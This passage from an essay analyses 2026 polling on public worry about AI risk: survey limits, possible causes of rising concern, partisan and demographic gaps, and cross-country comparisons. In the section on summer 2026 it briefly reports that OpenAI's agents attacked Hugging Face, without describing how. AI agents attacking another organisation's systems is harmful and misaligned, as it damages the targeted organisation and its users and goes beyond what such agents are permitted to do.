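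Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has about the best timing for measuring the film's effect. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults about AI between 17 February and 20 March, before the film opened, and asked 1,320 adults the same core questions between 16 June and 19 July. But surveys of this size can't reliably detect a national change smaller than about four points, which is a hundred times that 0.04. A film that raised concern by ten points among its viewers would have to reach 40% of adults to produce a four-point change, an audience on the scale of *The Day After*'s.

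A flat trend in opinion polls doesn't show that a film failed. But it does rule out the claim, which campaigners sometimes make, that a film transformed the national mood, because a change that large would show up in the polls.

### The summer of 2026

Polls are no better at explaining a rise in concern, and in the summer of 2026 there were several possible causes. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and employees of AI companies published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. People were also afraid for their jobs, and arguments about data centres grew angrier as the midterms approached. Early in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Politico began its interviews the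 next day, and *The AI Doc* reached Netflix on the day they ended.

To measure the effect of Amodei's warning, a researcher would need people who hadn't heard it, and there weren't many. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Comparing them with the rest would give a distorted result, because people chose for themselves whether to follow the news.

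The possible causes also affect each other. The attack on Hugging Face made the warnings more believable, and the warnings gave newspapers a reason to mention the attack again. People who already feared for their jobs may have paid more attention to both. CBS found that pessimism about AI was linked to fear about jobs, but job fears could make people pessimistic, or pessimists could expect to lose their jobs.

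Distrust of AI companies, at least, predates the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-May, 78% of Americans told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Most also believed that the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its September findings to a series of warnings that week. The timing makes this plausible, but Britons had also seen news about AI all summer, and worry caused by a warning may fade within months.

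Data centres are the easiest of these causes to study, because some places have them and others don't. Researchers could compare how opinion changed in counties with a new data centre and in similar counties without one, much as Jacobsen did with cinemas showing *An Inconvenient Truth*. They can't do this for Hugging Face, because everyone in the country heard about it at about the same time. Pollsters could still learn something by surveying the same people every month and asking, before mentioning any event, what they had recently heard about AI.

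### Who is more worried, and who is less

Views of AI risk now differ clearly by party in the United States. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans differ much less on whether AI might destroy humanity.

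| | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About three-quarters | About half |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% |

Most Trump voters see a real risk but are less willing to respond to it with a pause. This is probably partly because Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that competing with China on AI is very important. The 17% who are almost certain of disaster divide evenly between the two camps.

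Age and sex matter less. Adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but in the CBS poll, pessimism about AI wasn't closely related to age or party. Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 worries about AI and found that women were slightly more concerned than men. Together, all the personal characteristics it recorded explained only 8% of the variation in concern, so two people of the same age, sex and politics differ in their worry almost as much as two people picked at random.

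Polls give conflicting results on whether people who use AI worry about it more than those who don't. In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. But in YouGov's earlier poll about extinction, 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Both results could be right, because regular use may reassure people about everyday matters while also showing them how capable AI has become. The frequent users in the earlier poll were also probably enthusiasts who read a lot about AI, whereas by 2026 frequent users included a large part of the workforce.

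AI use varies by sex and work. In June 2025 YouGov found that 31% of American men and 20% of women had used AI to draft or proofread something. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters from early 2026, republished by The Greek Courier (2026), found that 77% of professional managers had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 50% of blue-collar workers and 30% of retired people. Negative views of AI were less common among better-educated voters. The people who dislike AI most therefore often have the least experience of it, and they are less likely to attend a lecture about it.

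Politico also asked its questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and that between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. Americans, at 63% and 48%, were not unusual on either question, but they were more likely to think humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. The average for that view across the six countries was 12%, so if the American figure was 17%, the average in the other five was about 11%.

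We can infer a little about causes from this comparison. Americans argued all summer about data centres and an election, yet people in five other countries were nearly as worried, so local American disputes can't be the main reason for the worry. A more likely cause is something all six countries shared, such as news of the attack, the company leaders' warnings or forty years of the same films.

Party differences were clearer in the United States than in Canada or Europe, but they exist outside the United States too. In Britain, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people's politics shaped how they judged various uses of AI, and that those on the right viewed the benefits more favourably.

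### Wide worry is not wide participation

A good poll can show that concern about AI is widespread, but not that the discussion has widened. It includes people of every age, income and party, but they only answer a stranger's questions for a few minutes. They don't hear evidence or argue with anyone, and they can't bring up a subject that the pollster left out.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, spoke to the Associated Press for its report on the AP-NORC poll. His main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He mentioned *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He has seen the film, is worried, and comes from outside the group that usually discusses AI risk, so a campaigner could count him as a success both in reaching new people and in raising concern. But he has no part in any decision about AI, and doesn't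 expect to have one.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the same complaint on behalf of the whole country at a forum in Washington that September, saying the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution. He was speaking as a campaigner, but the polls contain no evidence against his claim.

Pollsters could measure the breadth of engagement more directly than by asking about worry. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), for example, surveyed Americans on their willingness to engage with science related to AI. However, nine in ten Swiss households ignored their invitation to a citizens' assembly, which suggests that willingness is easy to overstate. Pollsters would learn more by asking people whether in the past year they had been to a meeting about AI, written to a representative about it or spoken up about its use at work, and then comparing those who had with everyone else.
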